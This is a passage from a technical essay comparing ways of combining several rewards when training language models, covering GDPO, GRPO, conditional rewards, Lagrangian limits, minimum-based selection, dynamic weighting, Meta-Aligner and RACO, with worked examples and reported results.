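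With totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.707 and 0.707, so the weighted sums (with weights of 1) are −1.414 and 1.414. With totals of 0 and 1, the responses tie on one reward, and the formula in step 1 would divide zero by zero, so implementations need a rule for ties. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets the standardised value to zero, which makes the weighted sums −0.707 and 0.707. If these two prompts made up the whole batch, step 3 would turn the sums into ±1.10 and ±0.55, keeping the two-to-one ratio.

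MO-GRPO already contained the first step, with equal weights. GDPO added the batch step, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Liu and colleagues report that some runs without this step failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies GDPO to molecule design, also found the step important for stable training.

GDPO doesn't recover every distinction. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, the standardised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel out and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

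How much of the lost information matters for training is also debatable. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that summing the rewards first gives identical advantages to any responses with the same weighted total, even when the rewards are continuous. But a developer who chose the weights carefully may well want equal totals to count equally. A mismatch in scale is more serious, because the totals then misrepresent what the developer wanted.

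### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. For tool calling, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples, sampling four responses to each prompt. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared the model's calls with reference calls. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The differences were smaller for the larger model, whose accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and whose share of correctly formatted outputs was 82.2% with GDPO and 81.6% with GRPO.

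The researchers also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a version that distinguishes a total of 1 from a total of 2. The smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the correct format. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. The difference in scale may have contributed too, since correctness scores can differ by up to 6 and format scores by only 1. When responses tie on correctness, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the effect of format on training, which otherwise stays small.

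In the mathematics experiments, a response earned one reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward of 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens. The team trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% before this training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO therefore avoided most of the accuracy loss but did not improve the score. It also reduced the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%, while GRPO reduced it to 10.8%.

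Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four. On the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

For coding, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems. The rewards were the share of tests passed and a length reward available only to programs that passed every test. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, with about the same number of overlong responses. The team then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. With all three rewards, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO's share of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower. GDPO's pass rates fell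 when the third reward was added, from 48.4% to 45.1% on the benchmark Taco, so the method didn't remove the competition between objectives.

### Do the gains hold up elsewhere?

Several papers have since used GDPO as a baseline, including *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) and *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The table shows percentages. Where there are two figures, the second is the share of responses with the required format or length. The studies used different benchmarks and settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

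| Study | Task and model size | GRPO on the summed reward | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 48.5 / 81.0 | 50.4 / 97.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 45.5 / 89.0 | 44.1 / 91.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mathematics, 7 billion | 58.3 / 90.3 | 57.5 / 93.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 |
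| Jiang and colleagues | Tool calling, 7 billion | 58.4 / 76.4 | 60.1 / 68.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 4 billion | 39.0 / 96.4 | 13.4 / 97.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 8 billion | 46.3 / 98.7 | 14.7 / 100.0 |

The tool-calling results mostly support GDPO, although its format score was lower than GRPO's in one of these comparisons. Its advantage largely disappears in mathematics. However, Zheng and colleagues measured their models after 50 steps, much earlier than the point at which Liu and colleagues saw GRPO decline. The difference between tool calling and mathematics would make sense if GDPO's main benefit is correcting differences in scale, because the tool-calling rewards have ranges of 6 and 1, while both mathematics rewards are 0 or 1.

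The collapse to about 14% that Jiang and colleagues report is harder to explain, because it left both models well below their scores before training. A variant that standardised each reward but skipped the batch step scored 38.8% and 45.4%. By their description, the two methods differ only in that step, yet Liu and colleagues found that it made training more stable. No other comparison here shows a similar collapse, so an unsuitable setting seems a more likely cause than a general flaw.

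*Two is better than one* (2026) ran a more controlled test, changing only the order of summing and standardising when training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was standardised first, but gradually fell when the rewards were summed first. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises four attempts to use variants of GDPO, with less favourable results. None beat a baseline that counted extra rewards only for correct answers. But one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence about the method itself.

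Standardising rewards also can't turn an objective into a strict requirement. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents that assist caregivers, objects that GDPO treats safety as one of five rewards, so an unsafe conversation with a task score of 8 could receive a higher advantage than a safe one with a task score of 5. The same objection applies to any weighted sum in which other rewards can offset a safety violation.

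### What changes with learned rewards

Liu and colleagues used only rule-based rewards, so they didn't test how GDPO handles a reward model. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) is a closer test because it combined a Bradley–Terry preference score with a 0/1 checklist of whether an image matched its description. Training an image generator on either reward alone made the other worse. Training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. This is encouraging, but the result is for images, not text.

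For text, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned reward model, which tends to prefer long answers, with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict, but a developer who wanted better answers might reasonably prefer a different balance, since MO-GRPO did not improve the reward-model score.

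Reward models learn from comparisons, so their scores may be reliable only as rankings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that keeps only each response's rank. In the four-response example, the scores 2, −4, 6 and 0 could become evenly spaced values of 0.33, −1, 1 and −0.33. One extreme score can no longer determine the spread, but a negligible difference between two responses counts as much as a large one.

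Learned rewards also gain influence because their scores rarely tie. A 0/1 verifier contributes nothing when all the responses to a prompt are correct or all are wrong. Zheng and colleagues measured a reward's total contribution by adding up its squared advantages over a batch of $B$ prompts:

$$E_k = B\,\pi_k\,(G-1),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of groups in which reward $k$ varies. If a verifier varies in 40% of groups and a reward model in all of them, the reward model contributes 2.5 times as much by this measure, even after standardisation with equal weights. Where every answer is wrong, the reward model alone decides which wrong answers to encourage.

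Zheng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the less active reward by the square root of the ratio, which would be about 1.6 for this verifier. They tested the correction only on rule-based rewards. In mathematics, the length reward's contribution fell below 4% of the correctness reward's once nearly all responses were short enough. With the simplest version of the correction, DeepSeek-R1-7B reached 99% compliance with the length limit after 50 steps, compared with 142 for GDPO, but its accuracy at step 50 was 1.5 points lower than GDPO's.

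### When a reward barely differs between responses

Standardising can amplify meaningless differences. Suppose the reward model in the first example had instead scored the four responses 1.002, 0.996, 1.006 and 1.000. The plain sums would be 2.002, 1.996, 1.006 and 1.000, so both right answers would rank first. But the standardised scores would be the same as in the table, because the gaps between the reward model's scores have the same proportions. Response 3, a wrong answer, would again beat response 2, a right one, because of a 0.01 difference in the reward model's scores that may be noise.

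*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that in GRPO with a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation puts a lower bound on the error in the estimated update, and this bound grows as the reward's variance shrinks. If the noise stays the same, halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. GDPO divides every reward in this way, so a reward that barely distinguishes the responses can add its noise at full weight.

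Rewards of 0 or 1 mostly avoid this problem. If 15 of 16 responses earn a 1 and the other earns a 0, the standard deviation is still 0.25. A reward model's scores, however, can be arbitrarily close together and still contain errors. Most of the rewards in GDPO's experiments were 0 or 1, and all came from deterministic checks, so those experiments could hardly reveal the weakness.

Summing the rewards first doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when rewards move in opposite directions, their sum can have a very small spread. For example, if four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0.02, 1 and 1 on another, their totals are 1, 1.02, 1 and 1. GRPO gives the second response an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others −0.5, even though the totals differ by only 0.02. In GDPO's second step,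 the four values stay within 0.02 of zero.

The small constant $\epsilon$ that many implementations add to the divisor does little to stop small score differences from being magnified. In the example with nearly tied scores, the standard deviation is about 0.004, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001 changes almost nothing. A fixed divisor based on the reward's usual spread would keep these differences small, which is a good reason to consider the fixed rescaling that Ichihara and colleagues tested, at least for learned rewards.

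Jiang and colleagues take the opposite approach to GDPO and give more weight to rewards with a larger spread, on the view that a small spread signals noise. Their method, DVAO, multiplies each standardised reward by its standard deviation, which cancels the division:

$$A^{\text{DVAO}}_j = \frac{\sum_k w_k\big(r_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}.$$

The numerator is the weighted sum minus its mean, so DVAO ranks the responses exactly as the plain sum does and changes only the size of the update. In the first example, it would again favour response 3. Jiang and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits the problem, but the rewards can still have different spreads. DVAO beat the plain sum in their mathematics tests, by 42.2% to 39.0% for the smaller model, but in the rerun by Zheng and colleagues its accuracy was about the same or slightly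 lower.

Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO also keeps the order of the summed rewards and changes only the divisor. Its average pass rate on coding benchmarks was still 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. Some of the improvement from these methods may therefore come from how strongly each prompt affects training rather than from a better balance between objectives.

A developer can't tell from spread alone whether a reward is useful or noisy. Ichihara and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 possible actions and three rewards, whose random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The noisiest reward also had the largest spread, and GRPO learned the other two slowly or not at all. Standardising helped because it reduced the noisiest reward's influence. Before standardising a learned reward, a developer could check whether two independently trained reward models agree on small differences.

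### When each prompt has only one reward

With routing by prompt, each response gets only one score, but differences in scale can still affect how much each kind of prompt influences training. GRPO removes these differences by standardising scores within each prompt's group, so multiplying every verifier score by ten would have no effect. Verifier scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 on a mathematics prompt give advantages of 0.87 and −0.87, and reward-model scores of 2, −4, 6 and 0 on a chat prompt give advantages between −1.20 and 1.20. The squared advantages add up to 3 in both groups.

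A developer who wants mathematics to count more therefore has to include more mathematics prompts or multiply their advantages after standardisation. Even a training set that is half verifiable and half chat, like those of Yin and colleagues, doesn't guarantee equal influence, because verifier scores tie across a whole group more often than reward-model scores do. If the developer stops dividing by the standard deviation, differences in scale return, and the advantages in this example would be 0.5 and −0.5 for mathematics but would range from −5 to 5 for chat.

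Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network, the value function, to predict the expected reward instead of comparing responses within a group. The advantage is based on the difference between the actual reward and that prediction. If mathematics rewards range from 0 to 1 and chat rewards from −4 to 6, chat prompts tend to produce much larger advantages.

Rewards with larger ranges also dominate the training of a shared value function, which typically minimises squared errors. An error of one tenth of the range is 0.1 for mathematics and 1 for chat, so its square is 100 times as large for chat. Standardising all the advantages together over the batch would not help, because it divides the mathematics and chat advantages by the same number. Ichihara and colleagues cite earlier research that found PPO sensitive to the scale of its rewards. With PPO, developers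 therefore need to rescale the rewards themselves, for example by subtracting the reward model's average score and dividing by its usual spread before training begins.

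## How the objective weights are chosen

Standardising rewards makes their weights easier to interpret, but developers still have to choose the weights. They usually do this by trial and error. They set the weights by hand, train a model, look at the scores and adjust, so each attempt requires a training run. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), a paper on networks that learn several tasks at once, warns that performance depends heavily on the weights and that even experienced practitioners can find them very difficult to choose.

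Changing the weights can also have surprisingly little effect. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems from the Math500 dataset. Simple rules assigned separate rewards of 0 or 1 for correctness, conciseness and clear step-by-step reasoning. The table shows three GRPO runs with fixed weights, in which conciseness and clarity split the weight not given to correctness about equally. Each figure is an average over the checkpoints on that run's Pareto front.

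| Weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| 0.334 | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |

Halving the weight on accuracy changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The run with the most weight on conciseness produced slightly longer responses than the run with the least.

### Which balances a weighted sum can reach

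Even with perfect training, a weighted sum may be unable to select some models on the Pareto front, like tutor D in the earlier example when tutor B was missing. Whether this can happen depends on which policies are available. The average score of a policy $\pi$ on objective $m$ is

$$J_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_m(x,y).$$

If a system uses policy $\pi_A$ with probability $\alpha$ and policy $\pi_C$ otherwise, its average on each objective $m$ is $\alpha J_m(\pi_A) + (1-\alpha) J_m(\pi_C)$. These averages lie on the line segment between the two policies' averages. If the developer can use any such random mixture, the set of attainable averages is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Every point on the Pareto front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum of the objectives.

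Tutor A scored 0.90 on accuracy and 0.40 on engagement, tutor C scored 0.60 and 0.85, and tutor D scored 0.75 and 0.60. If we assign each student to A or C by coin toss, the averages are 0.75 and 0.625. This mixture matches D on accuracy and exceeds it on engagement, so D is no longer on the Pareto front. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on engagement, A, C and every mixture of them have the same weighted sum, 0.70. Maximising the sum can therefore produce the balanced mixture, but doesn't favour it over A or C. The mixture is balanced only on average, since half the students still get tutor A, which scored 0.40 on engagement.

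A single model with limited capacity may be unable to imitate such a mixture. For example, suppose a very simple model writes two sentences, each either precise or lively. A response counts as accurate only if both sentences are precise, and as engaging only if both are lively. If the model makes each sentence lively independently with probability $q$, accuracy is $(1-q)^2$ and engagement is $q^2$. With $q = 0.5$, both are 0.25, whereas using one coin toss to choose the style of both sentences would give 0.5 for each. The weighted sum $w(1-q)^2 + (1-w)q^2$ is always highest at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$, so no value of $w$ makes a balanced version of this model optimal.

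*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums can't in general reach every Pareto-optimal solution for linear models that learn several tasks. The solutions they miss include ones with balanced performance across tasks. This is a possible problem for language models too, but they are far larger and aren't linear, so the result doesn't establish how often it occurs in them.

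Lu and colleagues argue that no fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs, because the relationship between a language model's parameters and its scores is non-convex. But the set of attainable scores can be nearly convex even when that relationship is highly non-convex. Their experiments don't measure how far from convex this set is for real language models.

### Equal weights can produce unequal gains

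Equal weights don't ensure that every objective improves. Shen and colleagues trained a mathematics model on preference pairs for accuracy and engagement, weighting the two objectives equally during both training and generation. The model scored 87.3% for engagement, compared with 59.2% for a model they had only fine-tuned on the preferred responses, but its accuracy was no better (72.5% compared with 73.0%).

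The two scores add up to 1.598 with the equal weights and 1.322 for the fine-tuned model, so the result is a clear improvement when measured by an equally weighted sum. In such a sum, a gain of 0.05 in engagement fully offsets a loss of 0.05 in accuracy. Training tends to favour the objective that offers the most reward for the least change to the policy, and a model can probably learn a livelier style more easily than it can learn to solve problems it used to get wrong.

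### Paying for the easy objective only after the hard one

If one objective matters more, the developer can make the reward for the other conditional on it. Liu and colleagues define a conditional reward as

$$\tilde r_k = \mathbb{1}[r_l \ge t]\; r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for the easier objective and $r_l$ the reward for the harder, more important one. The factor $\mathbb{1}[r_l \ge t]$ is 1 when the harder objective's reward reaches the threshold $t$, and 0 when it falls short. In their mathematics experiments, a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned the length reward only if its answer was correct.

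| Response | Plain sum | Sum with conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

With the plain sum, the model can earn a point just by stopping early, and a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. The conditional reward removes this shortcut and makes correctness count for more, because a short correct answer now scores 2 points more than a short wrong one instead of 1.

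Liu and colleagues compared this rule with lowering the weight on length, using DeepSeek-R1-7B. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. GRPO and GDPO both standardise the total, so a length weight of 0.25 has essentially the same effect as raising the correctness weight to 4 instead. The share of overlong responses on AIME problems moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly increased only at 0.25.

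The conditional reward had a stronger effect. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. GDPO's average accuracy over all five benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 70.3%, while GRPO's stayed at 68.3% even though its share of overlong responses rose from 0.9% to 10.7%. Making the length reward conditional also made the effect of lowering its weight more predictable, with overlong responses increasing steadily under both algorithms.

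A learned reward needs more care because its scores can be negative. Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and a reward model scores the explanation between −4 and 6. A correct answer whose explanation scores −4 totals −3, which ranks it below a wrong answer, since the rule gives wrong answers 0. To prevent this, the developer has to shift the reward model's scores so that the lowest is zero. The rule also provides no signal about the easier objective on prompts where every response fails the harder one.

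### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Developers often find it easier to state a limit than a weight. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained leaked solutions in 15.1% of conversations with a penalty of 1.25, and in 5.4% with a penalty of 1.5. A developer who would accept 10% would have to search for the right penalty between these values, perhaps over several training runs.

A Lagrange multiplier automates this search. If $J_{\text{task}}$ is the average task reward, $J_{\text{leak}}$ the leakage rate and $d$ the limit, the training problem becomes

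$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{leak}}(\theta) - d\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy with the current $\lambda$ and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_{\text{leak}} - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With a limit of 10% and a step size of 2, a leakage rate of 30% raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.4. If leakage then falls to 5%, $\lambda$ drops to 1.3. The penalty grows as long as the model exceeds the limit and shrinks once the model is safely below it.

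Dai, Pan and colleagues brought this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2024), which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The penalty for unsafe behaviour keeps rising until average harm is within the limit, which partly answers the objection that a high task score can compensate for an unsafe response. But individual conversations can still exceed the limit, and when a learned model measures harm, the limit applies only to that model's score.

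At each step, the policy still trains on a weighted sum, with $\lambda$ as one of the weights. If the limit falls where the boundary of the attainable set curves inward, no single value of $\lambda$ keeps the policy there, and training may swing between models that are too strict and models that are too lax.

### Rewarding the weakest objective

Another alternative to the sum is to judge each response by its lowest score. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, describe the average and the minimum as two cases of the generalised mean. For two scores $a$ and $b$ this is

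$$M_p(a,b) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(a^p + b^p)\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean of two scores $a$ and $b$ is their ordinary average when $p = 1$, and it approaches $\min(a,b)$ as $p$ falls towards $-\infty$. If one reply scores 0.9 for practical help and 0.3 for warmth, and another scores 0.6 and 0.55, the first has the higher average (0.60 against 0.575) but the second has the higher minimum (0.55 against 0.30).

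MINT uses the minimum to select training examples. A model writes eight candidate replies at each turn of a conversation, and an LLM judge scores each one from 0 to 1 on task progress and on emotional quality. The reply with the highest minimum becomes the preferred response $y^+$ and the one with the lowest minimum becomes the rejected response $y^-$. The researchers break ties by the sum, and discard the pair if the two minimums differ by less than 0.25. They then train with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage, by minimising

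$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

Tu and colleagues tested MINT on emotional support conversations, starting from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned on human replies. On 406 turns from conversations outside the training data, task progress rose from 0.53 to 0.72, emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71, and the average minimum from 0.37 to 0.64. In price negotiations, where they started from Gemma-3-27B without fine-tuning, the minimum rose from 0.583 to 0.657 over 103 turns.

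The gains were less consistent when the models held whole conversations with simulated partners. Against the fine-tuned support model, MINT's advantage in the minimum was 0.235 on the first turn and 0.145 over ten turns. Against the original Llama model, whose replies were warm but initially offered little practical help, the advantage disappeared by the fifth turn. In negotiation, it shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is.

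The experiment did not include a comparison model trained on pairs selected by the sum, so part of the gain may come from learning from the best of eight candidates. The same judge selected the training pairs and scored the results. It rated the trained model above the human supporters in the original conversations, but this is weak evidence of better support because the model had learned to produce responses that this judge scores highly.

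The minimum has a theoretical advantage because it can select points in a dent. If a developer multiplies engagement by 1.1 before taking the minimum, tutors A, C and D score 0.44, 0.60 and 0.66, so D is chosen. MINT also applies the minimum to individual responses, so a model that alternates between two lopsided kinds of reply doesn't count as balanced.

Taking the minimum of the scores only makes sense if their scales are comparable. With a 0/1 verifier and a subjective score between 0 and 1, the minimum is zero for a wrong answer and equals the subjective score for a correct one, so quality counts only when the answer is correct.

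### Weights that move during training

Objectives that are easy to learn can stop improving early in training. Lu and colleagues therefore propose two ways to adjust the training signal as the model learns.

The simpler one starts with weights that a person has chosen. After every training step, the program tests the model on validation problems and calculates how much the new scores extend the hypervolume, the region of score space that the checkpoints found so far cover. With two objectives, this is an area. Tutors A and C together cover an area of 0.63, and adding tutor B increases it to 0.69. The program multiplies the rewards in the next step by

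$$r_{\text{pareto}} = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}),$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the increase. For tutor B the multiplier would be 0.59, compared with 0.5 for a checkpoint that adds nothing.

This multiplier scales all objectives equally, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between objectives. It should have no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report differences with GRPO. With the accuracy-focused weights, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens, but with balanced weights accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. Chance variation or an implementation detail may explain these differences. The method also didn't consistently speed up training. It reached its Pareto front 2.5 steps sooner than the fixed weights with GRPO, but slightly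 later with the other two algorithms in the study.

Their other method does change the balance, and needs no human preferences. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla J_i$ for each objective, the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise that objective fastest.
2. Compute the objective's influence, $I_i = \big\langle \nabla J_i, \sum_k \nabla J_k \big\rangle$. This is large if the objective has a large gradient or if its gradient points in a similar direction to the others.
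3. Multiply each weight by $\exp(\eta I_i/\mu)$ and rescale the weights so that they sum to one. Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ limits the size of the change.
4. Update the model using the new weights.

Suppose the gradients for accuracy, clarity and conciseness are $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Their sum is $(1.8, 0.7)$, so the influences are 1.8, 1.58 and 0.35. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, weights that start equal become about 0.352, 0.344 and 0.304. Accuracy and clarity gain weight because their gradients point in similar directions.

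In experiments with Qwen3-8B, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method reached 83.6% accuracy and 98.0% clarity using 650 tokens. The fixed-weight runs in the table at the start of this section had about the same accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, accuracy was 80.2%, compared with at most 76.4% for fixed weights. With RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others, the method gave shorter and clearer responses, but its accuracy of 82.0% was below the best fixed-weight result of 83.0%. The method reached its Pareto front 6.1 steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70.

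Much of the gain with GRPO may come from training settings rather than changing the weights during training. Lu and colleagues used a decaying learning rate for this comparison and a constant one for the hypervolume tests. With the constant rate, a fixed accuracy weight of 0.25 gave 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and 97.0% clarity, nearly matching the results with changing weights. They also found limited gains on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses consistently reduced accuracy.

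A learned reward model with a wide range of scores could also gain weight just because of its scale. The influence formula includes the squared size of an objective's own gradient, so multiplying a reward by ten multiplies that part of its influence by 100. All the mathematics rewards in these experiments were 0 or 1, so the experiments couldn't reveal this problem.

### A network that sets weights for each prompt

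A medical question and a request for a joke probably call for different balances between caution and humour. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to produce a set of weights from each prompt. To guide the response, the program converts these weights into a vector and adds it to the language model's final hidden state, the internal representation from which the model predicts the next token.

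Fixed reward models then score the responses, and the program keeps the best 70%. It also uses the scores to calculate reference weights:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(r_l/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

If a response scores 1.0 for harmlessness and 0.5 for helpfulness, the reference weights are 0.73 and 0.27. These weights are based on the qualities the response already has rather than those it should have.

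Training has two loops. In the inner loop, the weight network stays fixed while the language model's side, which includes an added layer that converts the weights, learns to make the selected responses more probable given the weights. In the outer loop, the language model stays fixed while the weight network moves towards weights that make those responses easier to produce and towards the reference weights. In the main training phase, the original language model's parameters are frozen, so the inner loop updates only the added layer.

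Xu and colleagues tested Meta-Aligner on summarizing Reddit posts with Qwen3-0.6B and on general assistance with Qwen3-4B. They generated responses to 2,000 test prompts under various weightings and plotted the average scores. Meta-Aligner mostly achieved better trade-offs between objectives than the other methods. However, one method reached higher faithfulness scores while scoring much lower on another measure of summary quality, and another did slightly better on one summary score. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

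They also replaced the network's objective weights during training with weights from other sources. The learned weights did best, and weights calculated directly from the reward models' scores did worse than random ones. This suggests that a response's current scores may be a poor guide to the right balance. The formula also compares scores from different reward models, whose zero points are arbitrary, so adding 10 to every harmlessness score would move almost all of the reference weight to harmlessness.

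The researchers set the objective weights used in testing, rather than taking them from the network. The experiments therefore show that the network is useful during training, but not that it produces a balance people would want for a given prompt.

### When two objectives pull the parameters in opposite directions

Even well-chosen weights can produce an update that improves one objective and harms another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* by correcting the update itself. Their method, RACO, uses a DPO loss for each objective, so it learns from preference pairs and needs no reward model.

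Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for objective $i$. Ordinary weighted training computes $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$ and moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which lowers the weighted loss. An objective improves if its own gradient has a positive inner product with the update vector. RACO adds a correction:

1. Find the mixture $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$, with non-negative coefficients that sum to one, that minimises $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$. This gives more influence to objectives that $g_0$ neglects. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the correction.
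2. Reduce any coefficient $p_i$ that exceeds the objective's weight $w_i$ to that weight. This is the clipping step, and it gives the mixture $\tilde G_p$.
3. Use the corrected vector $G_0 = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G_p/\|\tilde G_p\|$ for the update.

In this example, $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1.5)$, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and $c = 0.7$. The weighted gradient is $(0.6, 0.3)$. The first step gives coefficients of about 0.48 and 0.52, and clipping reduces the second to 0.2. The last two columns show the inner products.

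| Method | Update vector | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Correction without clipping | (0.58, 0.77) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Correction with clipping | (0.92, 0.64) | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The weighted sum makes objective 2 worse. The correction without clipping improves both objectives equally, even though the developer prefers objective 1. With clipping, objective 1 improves much more and objective 2 still improves slightly. However, the clipped update doesn't always improve both. If $g_2$ is $(-2, 1)$ and $c$ is 0.8, the clipped update makes objective 2 worse, while the unclipped update improves both.

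Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, RACO approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Ordinary weighted training also stops at such points, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO can reach parts of the front that a weighted sum can't. Its advantage would have to come from taking a better path to such a point or from reaching a better one.

One experiment with RACO combines a checkable objective, conciseness, with a subjective one, quality. The researchers used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. People judged which summary in each pair was better, and a program identified the shorter one. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five different weightings and compared RACO with a plain weighted loss and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. RACO achieved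 the best trade-offs between quality and conciseness for both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality for Llama, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Clipping helped most when the weights were very unequal.

The safety experiments for RACO used BeaverTails, a dataset with separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two rival methods for four models. RACO's win rate ranged from 53.0% to 76.5% with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and from 47.0% to 71.1% with equal weights. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, it fell as low as 43.4%. RACO therefore did not always outperform the other methods, and its advantage was most consistent when the weights favoured helpfulness.

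### Whose preferences the weights express

Chen and colleagues describe RACO's weights as user-specified, but the weights must be set before training, so the "user" is whoever trains the model, not the person who later talks to it. The gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues doesn't assume human preferences, and gives more weight to objectives with large or mutually supporting gradients. That may be an efficient way to learn, but the size of a gradient isn't evidence of how much an objective matters to people. Lu and colleagues leave open how to decide which objective should take priority when a conflict can't be resolved.

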